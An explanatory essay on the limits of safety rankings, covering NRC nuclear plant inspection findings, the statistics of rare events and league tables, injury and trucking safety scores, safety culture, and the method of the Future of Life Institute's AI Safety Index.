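GAO did the same thing with increased oversight, reporting that the West had more than four times as many findings per quarter as the Southeast. Without the second division, the ratio is 2.8. Even that ratio is hard to interpret, because it divides findings from all quarters by the number of quarters under increased oversight.

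These problems do not make the NRC's explanations convincing, because a per-hour ratio of 2.3 is still large. But quoting GAO's ratio of 3.5 exaggerates the difference between the regions by more than half.

Comparisons of plants over time also need to account for how much inspection took place. The number of findings fell sharply in 2020, and *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2021) suggests that deferred inspections and late data during the pandemic may have contributed. A longer-lasting change is now under way. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC steered inspectors towards completing the minimum number of samples for each inspection procedure, which reduced inspection hours. NRC staff then recommended changes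 that could cut direct inspection hours by another 38%, according to *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026). If inspectors had 38% fewer hours and kept recording findings at the same hourly rate, a plant with 20 findings a year would drop to about 12 even if its safety had not changed.

### Stricter inspectors or worse plants

Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region looked for lower-level findings more aggressively than the others. They also said that some branch chiefs, who supervise the inspectors at two or three plants, had their own interpretations of what was serious enough to record. Inspectors could also choose how to count, so if they found five valves with the same fault, they could write one finding or five. This discretion makes counts from different regions hard to compare, though some officials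 thought it was a good feature of the system, and it may well be for supervising a single plant.

A low threshold for recording problems can also affect other indicators. When inspectors record a finding, they decide whether it reflects a wider weakness, such as poor human performance. They linked 66% of findings to such a weakness in the West and 50% in the Southeast. At the time, a plant with four findings in a year that shared a weakness could get a formal issue on its record. From 2001 to 2012, 86% of Western plants had at least one such issue, compared with 39% of Southeastern plants. Part of this difference follows automatically from the larger number of findings in the West, so the issues are not independent confirmation that Western plants had worse management.

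Serious findings suggest that the plants were more alike than total findings imply. Western reactors had 2.2 serious findings each, compared with 1.9 in the Southeast. If they had been 2.7 times worse in every respect, they would have had about 5.2. Only 1.4% of the West's findings were serious, compared with 3.3% of the Southeast's, as one would expect if Western inspectors recorded more trivial problems. Alternatively, small and serious faults may have different causes, so that a plant can have many of one and few of the other.

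The Midwest is an exception. It had the highest rate of serious findings per reactor, twice that of the Southeast, which had the lowest. GAO attributed this to one grade of violation, which the Midwest recorded more than three times as often as the other regions. Based on the plant counts in CBS News's *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*, four single-reactor plants (Davis-Besse, Kewaunee, Perry and Palisades) accounted for 39 of the Midwest's 93 serious findings. Serious findings still varied less across regions than lower-level ones did, and chance could explain part of the variation because the counts are small.

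NRC officials said they handled serious findings more consistently because headquarters staff helped review them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it should be. The NRC's assessment of its own performance in 2015 stated that an independent auditor had verified the ratings of all findings worse than Green. When the agency's Inspector General asked for documentation of this, NRC managers could not produce any, according to *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2016).

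GAO recommended that the NRC analyse the causes of the regional differences. The NRC (2013) agreed in a letter to Congress, but maintained that its oversight process was reliable and effective. It then ran a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions tried to identify shortcomings in plants' performance and judge how significant they were. This is a much better test of reliability than comparing regional totals, because everyone judges the same cases, so differences between plants can't explain any disagreement.

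The staff finished their analysis in December 2014. The NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reports that they confirmed that regions applied some of the guidance differently, but found no link between these differences and inspectors' experience. They thought that the guidance on very minor problems needed clarifying and that the regions might be training inspectors inconsistently. The inconsistency had lasted longer than it might have because the NRC's yearly self-assessments had concentrated on serious findings. The analysis establishes that inspectors contributed to the gap, but not how much of the 2.7 was due to them, and fleet ownership could still explain some of it.

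In 2016 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the guidance questions inspectors used to separate minor problems from recordable ones encouraged "a large degree of subjectivity". One question was whether a shortcoming had adversely affected the objective of a safety cornerstone. Inspectors and managers said these objectives were so broad that they could argue this about nearly any shortcoming. *Status of Recommendations* (NRC Office of the Inspector General) records that in 2020 the Inspector General closed its recommendation to fix the questions, after the NRC had worked with its regional offices on a revision.

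The 2021 audit found that staff were following the screening guidance. But they had incorrectly entered 50 of the 142 violations it checked from the separate enforcement system in the NRC's database. Many of the errors were clerical, such as a missing identification number, but 13 entries did not belong in that category. Because these violations are a small part of the total, the errors matter most to anyone counting these violations separately.

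The regional gap has persisted despite these efforts. From 2022 to 2024, Western plants still received Green findings at more than twice the rate of Southeastern plants, according to *Terrible Thirteen* (Union of Concerned Scientists).

None of this shows which region has the right threshold. Plant managers complained to GAO that large numbers of minor findings divert limited resources to problems that hardly matter. Safety critics quoted by CBS News worried instead that inspectors elsewhere were missing small problems that could build up into large ones. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC Region I is Number 1*, judged the Northeast's office the best of the four and singled out the Southeast's as one that needed to improve. His test was whether the NRC had missed chances to find problems earlier, so a low count of findings could be a bad sign.

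### Lists of the worst plants

The CBS News story, written by the Associated Press before GAO released its study, said the regional variations did not appear to reflect real differences in how reactors performed. GAO was less definite and thought the causes were still unclear. The story then used the same counts to list the five plants with the most lower-level violations per reactor: Cooper in Nebraska with 363, Wolf Creek in Kansas with 266, Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Perry in Ohio with 256 each, and River Bend in Louisiana with 240.

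Three of the five were in the West and two in the Midwest, the regions where inspectors recorded the most findings. Each of the five also had only one reactor, which puts a plant at a disadvantage in a list like this. If every plant has 40 findings about things its reactors share, such as the emergency plan, and 60 about each reactor, a plant with one reactor has 100 findings per reactor. A plant with two has 160 findings, or 80 per reactor, even though it is no better run.

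The story also listed the five plants with the highest number of serious violations per reactor: Davis-Besse (14), Kewaunee (nine), and Perry, Palisades and Fort Calhoun (eight each). Kewaunee and Perry were on both lists, but Cooper, the worst plant by minor violations, was missing from this one. Which plant ranks worst therefore depends on whether minor or serious violations are counted.

Other outlets simplified the study further. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety headlined its story *Report Finds Inconsistency in U.S. Nuclear Plants' Safety* (2013), although GAO had found inconsistency in how many findings the NRC recorded. Atomic Insights, in *Associated Press's slanted interpretation of recent GAO report on US nuclear regulator*, objected to calling problems "safety violations" when the NRC considers them to have very low significance. The objection has some merit, but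 the AP story explained that the lower-level violations posed very low risk.

Anyone can now make such a list, since the online *Findings Search* (NRC) sorts findings by site, region and year. The *Terrible Thirteen*, a more careful example, counts each plant's findings from 2022 to 2024, treats one White finding as worth five Greens, and lists single-reactor and multi-reactor plants separately to avoid the problem with shared findings. River Bend came out worst among single-reactor plants with 70 points, followed by Grand Gulf with 58 and Waterford with 52. All three are in the West and belong to one company, Entergy.

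The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that regional differences may explain some of this, since the West has 22% of the country's plants and 38% of the plants on the list. These differences could change the order a lot. If the entire gap came from stricter inspectors, halving the Western plants' Green findings would be a crude correction. River Bend would then have 40 points, just behind Fermi in the Midwest with 41, and Grand Gulf would fall from second to sixth of the seven single-reactor plants listed. This probably overcorrects, because some of the gap may be real.

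The same regional office inspects all of the roughly 12 plants in the West. Three of Entergy's four plants there are on the list, but only two of the other eight are. Strict regional standards can't explain this difference, so it is better evidence of a problem at Entergy than the national order is, although with so few plants it is far from conclusive. It also counts against assuming that fleet plants always do better, since Entergy's plants are a fleet.

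### Differences in design and location

Even inspectors who agree with each other can give different colours to similar faults. NRC officials told GAO about two plants where faulty components had put auxiliary feedwater pumps out of action. These pumps help to cool the reactor when the main water supply fails. The NRC rated one finding Green and the other White because the faults affected the safety of the two plants differently. Such ratings depend on factors such as a plant's backup equipment and how long the pump was out of action.

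Suppose that two plants each need the pump once every 10 years on average, and that the pump is broken for a month at both. At the first plant, the backups would fail 1 time in 1,000. The fault therefore adds 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/12, or about 8 in a million, to that year's chance of core damage, and the finding is White. At the second plant, the backups would fail 1 time in 10,000, so the added risk is about 0.8 in a million and the finding is Green. The first plant should rank worse for risk but not for maintenance, which was equally bad at both.

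Plants can also be ranked directly by their calculated *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. This measure takes design and location into account and has the same unit everywhere. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, the news site msnbc.com used NRC estimates to rank American reactors by the yearly chance that an earthquake would damage the core. Indian Point 3, near New York City, had the highest chance, at 1 in 10,000. Reactors on the Californian coast ranked lower because their designs allowed for much stronger earthquakes.

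The NRC replied that it had not ranked plants by earthquake vulnerability and that the reporter had worked from partial information. It also said comparisons were misleading because it evaluated each plant individually for the geology of its site. This last argument is weak on its own, because individual assessments can be comparable if they use the same methods, just as doctors can compare the blood pressure of patients they examine separately. A better objection is that the NRC made these estimates to decide whether earthquake risk needed more study, and did not regard them as definitive for any single plant.

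NUREG-1560, a 1997 NRC staff review of risk studies that owners had carried out on their own plants, found that calculated core damage frequencies varied widely, even among plants of similar type. It attributed this partly to real differences in design, such as the systems that supply cooling water and electricity, and partly to the analysts' modelling assumptions and data, including how likely they thought operators were to make mistakes.

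Suppose a plant's core can be damaged only if the automatic cooling fails, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and the operators then fail to start a backup. An analyst who thinks operators would fail 1 time in 10 gets a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, while one who thinks they would fail 1 time in 100 gets 1 in 100,000. If the two analysts assessed identical plants, a ranking would show one as ten times more dangerous than the other. Calculated risk is more useful for comparing two designs in the same model, because the estimates then share many assumptions.

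### When looking for faults makes a plant look worse

Plants also find and report many of their own faults. The number a plant reports depends on how many faults it has, what share of them it finds, and what share of those it reports. If a careful plant has 100 faults and finds and reports 80, while a careless plant has 200 and finds and reports 40, ranking the plants by fewest reported faults would put the careless one first. An AI developer that discloses its incidents can face the same problem.

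Publishing such a ranking could also make the data worse, because a plant can improve its position by looking less hard for problems. Even confidential ratings can have this effect if money depends on them. GAO reported that the insurer NEIL uses INPO's ratings as one factor in setting premiums. A poor rating could therefore raise an owner's premium, which gives the owner a reason to be less candid with INPO.

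The NRC tries to reward plants for finding their own problems. If a plant finds a problem and is already dealing with it, and the NRC preliminarily judges it Green, the agency leaves it out of its assessment of the plant. The NRC also normally waives the fine for a violation that the plant identifies and corrects promptly and thoroughly. Plants therefore risk much less by reporting minor faults, but the count of findings becomes harder to interpret. A plant can have few findings because it has few faults, because it finds its faults before the inspectors do, or because nobody finds them.

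Lochbaum proposes looking at how each problem came to light. He counts it as a sign of good performance when staff find a fault because they went looking after a similar problem at another plant, and as a sign of poor performance when they find a leaking pipe by stepping into knee-deep water. The NRC similarly distinguishes faults that plant staff identify from "self-revealing" ones. One official told GAO that the NRC might treat a pool of oil on the floor beside a diesel generator as self-revealing even if plant staff saw it first. The plant might still get some credit, for instance if its staff then worked hard to find the root cause.

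## Why accidents are too rare to rank by, and how well the substitutes work

Serious accidents are so rare that counting them gives almost no information about which plant is safer. A count would otherwise avoid most of the disagreements between inspectors, because it is clear whether a reactor core has melted. Raters instead count more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, injuries or broken rules, and assume that these reflect the chance of a disaster. Some of these substitutes are still too rare to separate one organisation from another, and others have little to do with disasters.

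### What a clean record is worth

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the *Poisson distribution*. If a plant averages μ events in a period, the probability of exactly k events is μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The average μ is the yearly rate multiplied by the exposure in years. The probability of no events is e^(−μ).

Suppose one reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and another has 1 in 10,000. Over ten years, their expected numbers of accidents are 0.0001 and 0.001, so the probability that neither has an accident is e^(−0.0011), or about 99.9%. A ranking based on accidents would almost certainly show a tie, even though core damage is ten times as likely at the second reactor.

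A clean record is very weak evidence of safety. If an analyst thinks a reactor is equally likely to be the safer or the more dangerous of two kinds, ten years without an accident should raise the probability that it is the safer kind from 50% to 50.02%. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the more dangerous reactor would have to run for about 30,000 years to have a 95% chance of at least one accident.

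An accident-free record also limits how high the accident rate could plausibly be. The 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of accident-free years. For a reactor with 40 such years, the limit is 0.075 accidents a year, or one every 13 years, which is 750 times the rate at the more dangerous reactor in the example. Combining the records of all American reactors gives a much tighter limit, but only on the industry's average rate, which can't be used to rank individual reactors.

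Unplanned shutdowns are common enough for plants' counts to differ, but one year's counts are still too unreliable to rank them by. If one plant averages one shutdown a year and another averages two, the better plant has about a 61% chance of having fewer in any given year, a 21% chance of tying and an 18% chance of having more. Five years of data raise the chance of the right order to about 88%. But a plant can change owners or managers in that time, so the earlier counts may not reflect how it is run now.

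Chance alone can also make identical reactors look very different in a ranking. If 95 identical reactors each averaged one unplanned shutdown a year, about 35 of them would have none in a given year and about eight would have three or more.

Some of the events that raters count are *precursors*, lesser events that could have led to an accident if other defences had also failed. A shutdown caused by the loss of the main cooling water is a precursor to core damage, while a worker's cut finger is not. If a plant has one such shutdown every ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, these shutdowns add 1 in 10,000 a year to the plant's core damage frequency. Precursors are useful because they are more frequent than accidents and have a known connection to them. But the 1 in 1,000 has to come from a risk model, so the result depends on the analyst's assumptions.

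### How far chance can move a rank

Ranking schools and hospitals is difficult even though they have far more exam results and deaths to count than nuclear plants have accidents. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argued in *League tables and their limitations* (1996) that anyone who publishes a rank should also publish an uncertainty interval for it.

To calculate such an interval, a computer picks a plausible true rate for each institution, given its data, ranks the institutions by those rates, and repeats the process thousands of times. If a hospital ranks between 4th and 31st in the middle 95% of the repetitions, its true rank could reasonably be anywhere in that range.

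One of Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's examples was heart surgeons in New York. In 1993 the state published death rates for 87 named surgeons after coronary bypass operations from 1990 to 1992. To allow for differences between patients, it divided each surgeon's death rate by the rate it expected for patients that ill, then multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. They analysed the first 17 surgeons in the published data, four of whom appear here.

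| Place among the 17 | Operations | Deaths | Adjusted death rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 613 | 5 | 1.04% | 0.33–2.42% |
| 5th | 618 | 12 | 2.19% | 1.13–3.82% |
| 13th | 762 | 19 | 3.43% | 2.06–5.36% |
| 17th | 222 | 13 | 5.45% | 2.90–9.32% |

The intervals for the first and last surgeons don't overlap, so the data can distinguish between them. But the surgeons ranked 5th and 13th may well be equally good. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the top or bottom half of the list.

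In a single year, 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the state's list to the other. A random shuffle would have moved about 50%. Other researchers had suspected that the state was adjusting badly for how ill the patients were, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that so much movement was inevitable among surgeons with broadly similar results.

They found much the same for schools. Using results for 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, and adjusting for the students' earlier grades, they estimated that about two thirds of all pairs of institutions were too close to separate. In a smaller set of schools in one local authority, they could not distinguish any two schools by the change in results between 1993 and 1994.

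Later work on hospitals reached similar conclusions. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine units for six years and found that the uncertainty intervals for their mortality overlapped widely and their ranks changed substantially from year to year. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, called ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance" and warned that they could unfairly penalise or credit small clinics.

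Small institutions tend to appear at both ends of a ranking because a few events can change their rates a lot. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average, and moves it most where there is least data. Suppose reactors average one unplanned shutdown a year, and the differences between them justify giving that average the same weight as four years of a reactor's own record. The estimate for each reactor is (4 + its shutdowns) / (4 + its years of operation). A new reactor with no shutdowns in its first year gets 4/5, or 0.8 a year, while an old one with none in 20 years gets 4/24, or about 0.17. A simple average would give both of them zero, the mistake that put Vogtle Unit 3 level with LaSalle in Beyond Nuclear's table.

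Before shrinkage, three of the 17 New York surgeons had death rates that differed significantly from the state average, two higher and one lower. Afterwards only one did. The ranks also became less certain, even though the individual estimates had become more accurate, because shrinkage moved the estimates closer together, so smaller chance errors could change their order.

The method assumes that institutions are broadly similar until the data show otherwise. That is reasonable for estimating a typical plant's shutdown rate, but it can hide a dangerous plant with a short record. In the example, a reactor with four shutdowns in its first year gets an estimate of only 8/5, or 1.6 a year. A regulator that has to rank the reactor should use the shrunken estimate, but it would still be sensible to send an inspector to find out why there were four shutdowns.

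Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought rankings could identify institutions at the extremes for further study but could not support a verdict on any one of them. The NRC's staff had reached a similar view in 1978, when they called their groups of plants a "director of attention".

### Injury rates

Many companies judge their own safety, and that of their contractors, by the *total recordable incident rate*. In the United States, a work injury or illness is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. All recordable incidents count equally, so a cut that needs stitches counts as much as a death. The rate is the number of recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a rate of 1.0 means roughly one recordable incident a year for every 100 full-time employees.

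Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, used the Poisson distribution to work out how precise the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is. A company with one incident in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but its 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place, and about 30 billion hours to justify two.

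They also compared two imaginary companies. One had seven incidents in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and the other had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first looks almost twice as dangerous, but its confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.95 contains all of the other's, 0.54 to 1.19. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but a direct test shows no significant difference between these two. If the companies were equally safe, the first would still have at least seven of the 31 incidents about 13% of the time.

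Hallowell and colleagues then tested the rate on 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations. They fitted a statistical model to each organisation's past rates and checked how well it predicted other data. They concluded that the rate was 96% to 98% random, that predicting future rates reasonably well took at least 100 months of data, and that the rate had no detectable association with deaths.

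These results are less reliable than the calculations. The paper defines the 96% to 98% in one place as the share of trials in which its best model failed to predict the observed rate, and in another as the share of changes in the rate that come from chance. Neither would show that all companies are equally safe. A company's rate can vary widely from month to month while its long-run average stays well above a competitor's, which is presumably why 100 months of data were more useful.

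The size of the dataset is also hard to believe. The researchers say it covers 3.26 trillion hours of work, and Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) repeat the figure in the peer-reviewed version. Over 15 years, that would take about 109 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction firms could employ. If the figure is a mistake, it does not affect the calculations for imaginary companies, but it is a reason to be cautious about the results from real ones. The finding on deaths needs particular caution, because deaths are rare and a study can easily miss a weak link with them.

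Still, the link is likely to be weak in some industries. Most recordable injuries come from things like falls, cuts and strains, while explosions and large chemical releases come from failures of *process safety*, the control of hazardous materials and energy. A company can reduce injuries by making its staff wear gloves and hold the handrail, yet leave a faulty level gauge unrepaired.

The best-known example is BP's refinery in Texas City. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP later appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

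Even if BP had known its true injury rate, it would have learned little about the tower's instruments or pressure-relief system. To know its explosion risk, a refinery has to measure things that lead to explosions, such as overdue tests of safety equipment, small leaks and alarms that operators ignore.

*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a substitute closer to the causes of death. Observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a heavy load on a crane, and check whether an adequate safeguard protects workers from each one. The score is the percentage of these hazards that are controlled. If observers check 200 hazards and find 180 controlled, the score is 90%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points if the checks are independent. That is far more precise than an injury rate based on one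 or two incidents. But testing whether sites with better scores have fewer deaths would take data from a very large number of sites.

### Safety scores for trucking companies

Trucking should be easier to score than nuclear power, because crashes are much more common. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking companies, has used its Safety Measurement System since 2010 to decide which of them need attention. The system scores companies in seven categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, based on roadside inspections, crash reports and investigations.

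Truck crashes are too rare to rank small trucking companies by. Suppose a typical truck crashes once every 20 years. A company with five trucks will average 0.25 crashes a year, and a company of the same size with twice the risk will average 0.5. In any one year, the chance that neither has a crash is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. The regulator can instead count violations found at roadside inspections, which are more common, but it then has to decide how much a worn tyre or an incomplete logbook adds to the risk of a crash.

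FMCSA at first published percentiles that ranked each company against others. In 2015 Congress ordered the agency to remove them from public view and to commission a study from the National Academies, according to CCJ's *FMCSA says it has submitted to Congress plan to overhaul CSA*. Congress wanted the scores to reflect a company's risk of future crashes more accurately and fairly, an unusually direct demand for predictive validity.

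The National Academies' 2017 review, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*, found the system sound in concept but recommended developing a more principled statistical model, based on *item response theory*, to replace its scoring method. This approach comes from educational testing. It treats each type of violation like an exam question and uses the whole pattern of answers to estimate an underlying quality, in this case a company's commitment to safety. The data, rather than experts, would then largely determine how much each violation counted.

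The agency tested the idea. FCCR's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers* reports that the agency then rejected the recommendation and, in February 2023, proposed changes to its existing system instead, including combining similar violations into groups. Overdrive's *FMCSA to move ahead with revamped CSA scores* adds that the changes would give more weight to recent violations, alter the thresholds for intervention and update the factor that corrects for exposure, meaning how heavily a company uses its trucks.

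FMCSA announced in November 2024 that it would go ahead with the overhaul, but gave no starting date (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2024). FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still listed the overhaul as planned. The proposal drew only 176 public comments, 111 of which addressed the changes, although the scores affect many companies.

The Federal Register (2024) records that ATA, the trucking industry's main trade association, wanted the regulator, FMCSA, to call its scoring categories "compliance categories" instead of "safety categories". FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* uses ATA's term. That term is more accurate because many of the scores measure whether a company follows rules, and FMCSA would need separate evidence to show that companies with better scores will have fewer crashes.

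FMCSA has also made it easier to correct the records behind the scores. The Trucker's *FMCSA: All 50 states now comply with revised DataQs review requirements* describes a new three-stage process for companies and drivers who challenge an inspection or crash report. The officer who wrote the report can no longer be the only person to reject a correction, and states must complete the first review within 21 days. The Trucker notes that the agency has not published national data showing whether reviews have become faster or corrections more common. More accurate violation records will help to predict crashes only if violations are a good predictor of crashes.

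### Whether nuclear ratings gave warning

Davis-Besse received a top rating for 2001, even though its reactor vessel was already corroding. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the vessel's steel head over several years. The NRC eventually gave the corrosion a Red finding, but only after workers had discovered it.

A task force that the NRC set up afterwards made more than 50 recommendations. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) lists several that concerned the Reactor Oversight Process, including improving the indicator for leaks from unidentified sources, giving inspectors specific guidance on boric acid, and following up problems that had persisted for years. These all address faults in what the NRC measured and inspected, and combining the existing indicators differently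 would not have revealed the cavity.

The NRC's risk calculations did not help either. Before the discovery, the agency had to decide whether the owner could delay shutting the reactor down for an inspection. GAO found in 2004 that some of the risk analysis behind this decision was incomplete and faulty. Analysts can estimate the probability of a rare accident without waiting for one to happen, but only if they have included the fault that would cause it.

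GAO's 2006 review looked for early warning signs in the 2001 to 2005 results for all 103 reactors and in detailed records for 11 of them. The NRC had set the thresholds for its performance indicators so that about 5% of plants would be worse than Green on each one. But only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports, or about 0.5%, were worse than Green. Four of the 15 indicators had never been worse than Green at any plant, and 46 reactors had never had an indicator worse than Green.

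Industry officials told GAO that the Green ratings reflected good performance. Several plant managers said they watched the thresholds closely and often acted well before an indicator crossed one. If that meant repairing equipment, the indicators were improving safety even though they no longer distinguished one plant from another. But GAO also found several cases where an indicator stayed Green while what it measured had problems. At one plant, the indicator for the sirens and other equipment that warn nearby residents had always been Green, although inspectors noted that the equipment did not always work properly.

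Inspection findings varied more between plants, but grading them could take a long time. Industry officials said that most findings are Green, so a single White can put a plant in the bottom quarter for performance, and owners therefore work hard to dispute the grade. At the plants GAO studied, the NRC took between 24 days and more than 200 days to decide how significant a serious finding was. Owners fixed the immediate problem in the meantime, but the extra inspection that might have found related problems had to wait.

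GAO found another promising sign in formal issues recorded for weaknesses in human performance or in how a plant identified and fixed problems. During the five years, five reactors reached the highest level of oversight that still allowed them to operate, and all five had such an issue on their record before or during that time. Inspectors likewise told GAO that plants often decline because of complacent managers, human errors or a failure to correct known faults.

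It is hard to tell how much warning these issues gave. "Before or during" includes issues that the NRC opened only after it had increased its oversight, when extra inspections gave it more chances to find them. The issues were also common, and between 13 and 30 reactors had at least one in any given year. The chance that five reactors picked at random would all have had one is 1 in 32 if half of all reactors had one at some point, and almost 1 in 4 if three quarters did. Even if all five had been among the 30 reactors with an issue in the busiest year, the other 25 would have been false alarms by this test.

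Even Red findings are too rare for a good test of whether ratings predict trouble. From 2001 to 2005, the NRC issued them at only four plants. Suppose that 10% of reactors have a poor rating, and that a poor rating means five times the risk of a Red. On average, 36% of the Reds would then come from poorly rated reactors. But with four cases, there would be about a 1 in 6 chance that none did, and highly informative ratings would then look worthless.

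### Safety culture as an early sign

GAO thought the NRC was missing signs of a weak *safety culture*, which it described as the characteristics of an organisation that ensure safety issues get the attention they deserve. By 1989 the NRC had recognised that safety culture mattered, but it thought plant owners were responsible for maintaining it, and worried that assessing it directly would mean interfering in how they managed their plants.

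Events at Salem and Hope Creek, two neighbouring plants in New Jersey, helped to change this. In 2004 the NRC confirmed problems with the safety culture there, but concluded that its rating system, the Reactor Oversight Process, gave it no adequate way to monitor them. It had to depart from its normal rules to increase oversight.

In July 2006, the NRC told inspectors to check every finding against more detailed definitions of human performance and problem-solving, and gave itself the option of asking an owner to assess its safety culture if the same weakness persisted. Some in the industry objected that safety culture was too intangible to measure without undue subjectivity. Plant managers complained that they did not always know why inspectors had linked a finding to a wider weakness, or what they had to do to clear it. These are problems of reliability, which an indicator could have even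 if it gave earlier warning.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop specific indicators of safety culture at plants. GAO later marked this as done, but it describes the result as a measure of how well the NRC's own initiative was working, plus new questions in the agency's surveys about its oversight. Neither measures the safety culture at a particular plant. The NRC did more to meet a separate recommendation by creating a web page that listed the plants with open issues, of which there were eight at first.

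Asking a plant's workers is a more direct approach. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used an INPO survey of about 2,900 people at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites where workers gave more favourable answers tended to do better on several measures of performance in the same period. The study also found more tentative evidence of a link with later performance.

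The link between workers' answers and performance in the same period is weaker evidence that the answers predict performance, because either could influence the other. Workers at a plant that has just had several unplanned shutdowns may give gloomier answers because of the shutdowns. A link with later performance is harder to explain this way, but the explanation is still possible if bad years tend to follow bad years. The performance measures were themselves substitutes for accidents, since no study of 63 sites could follow them for long enough to count meltdowns.

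A real correlation can still be too weak to rank by. Suppose survey scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.51. If the true correlation were 0.3 and both measures followed a bell curve, the survey would put two sites in the right order about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. That would help an inspector choose which site to visit first, but a published ranking would put about two in every five pairs in the wrong order.

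## How AI developers are scored

The groups that score AI developers have no inspectors, so they rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, and on tests of released models. The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes about twice a year. In early December 2026, FLI's homepage still listed the fourth edition, Summer 2026, as the current one.

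The other schemes are narrower. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated how companies try to prevent catastrophes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose and isn't presented as a safety score.

### Companies, indicators and evidence

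To choose the nine companies, FLI started with a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether each company was still investing in new models, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, was new to the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. FLI did not assess the many developers with weaker models. Some of those developers may do less about safety than Mistral, so the lowest-ranked company in the index is not necessarily the worst in the industry.

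The 37 indicators belong to six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its leading model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test it too.
- **Current Harms** (9) covers benchmark results, safeguards, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4) covers the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
- **Existential Safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
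- **Governance & Accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (10) covers what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary codes it has signed, how it reports incidents and what it says to lawmakers.

FLI's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from documents the companies had published, such as research papers, policies and *system cards* (reports that describe a model's abilities and safety tests). Staff added benchmark results and news reports, which sometimes revealed practices a company had not disclosed.

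On 20 April, FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

The staff then organised the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain. Each sheet also summarises relevant law, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It explains Chinese rules in more detail, because American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments while Chinese companies more often follow draft laws and government standards. FLI concedes that it isn't obvious which of these a company is more likely to keep to. It leaves that question to the reviewers, so two of them could reasonably give a Chinese company different grades based on the same sheet.

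Seven reviewers graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. FLI chose them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Some have strong public views on the companies, and one, David Krueger, called the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on FLI's website. A panel pessimistic about the whole industry might grade every company more harshly without changing the order.

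### What a grade is based on

Reviewers read everything on a domain's sheet and give each company one grade for the domain, rather than grading each indicator separately. Nobody outside the panel can therefore tell how much any single practice contributed to the grade.

The longest part of the sheet covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do or help with something catastrophic. FLI took one leading model from each company and recorded its tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against its developers, and manipulation of people.

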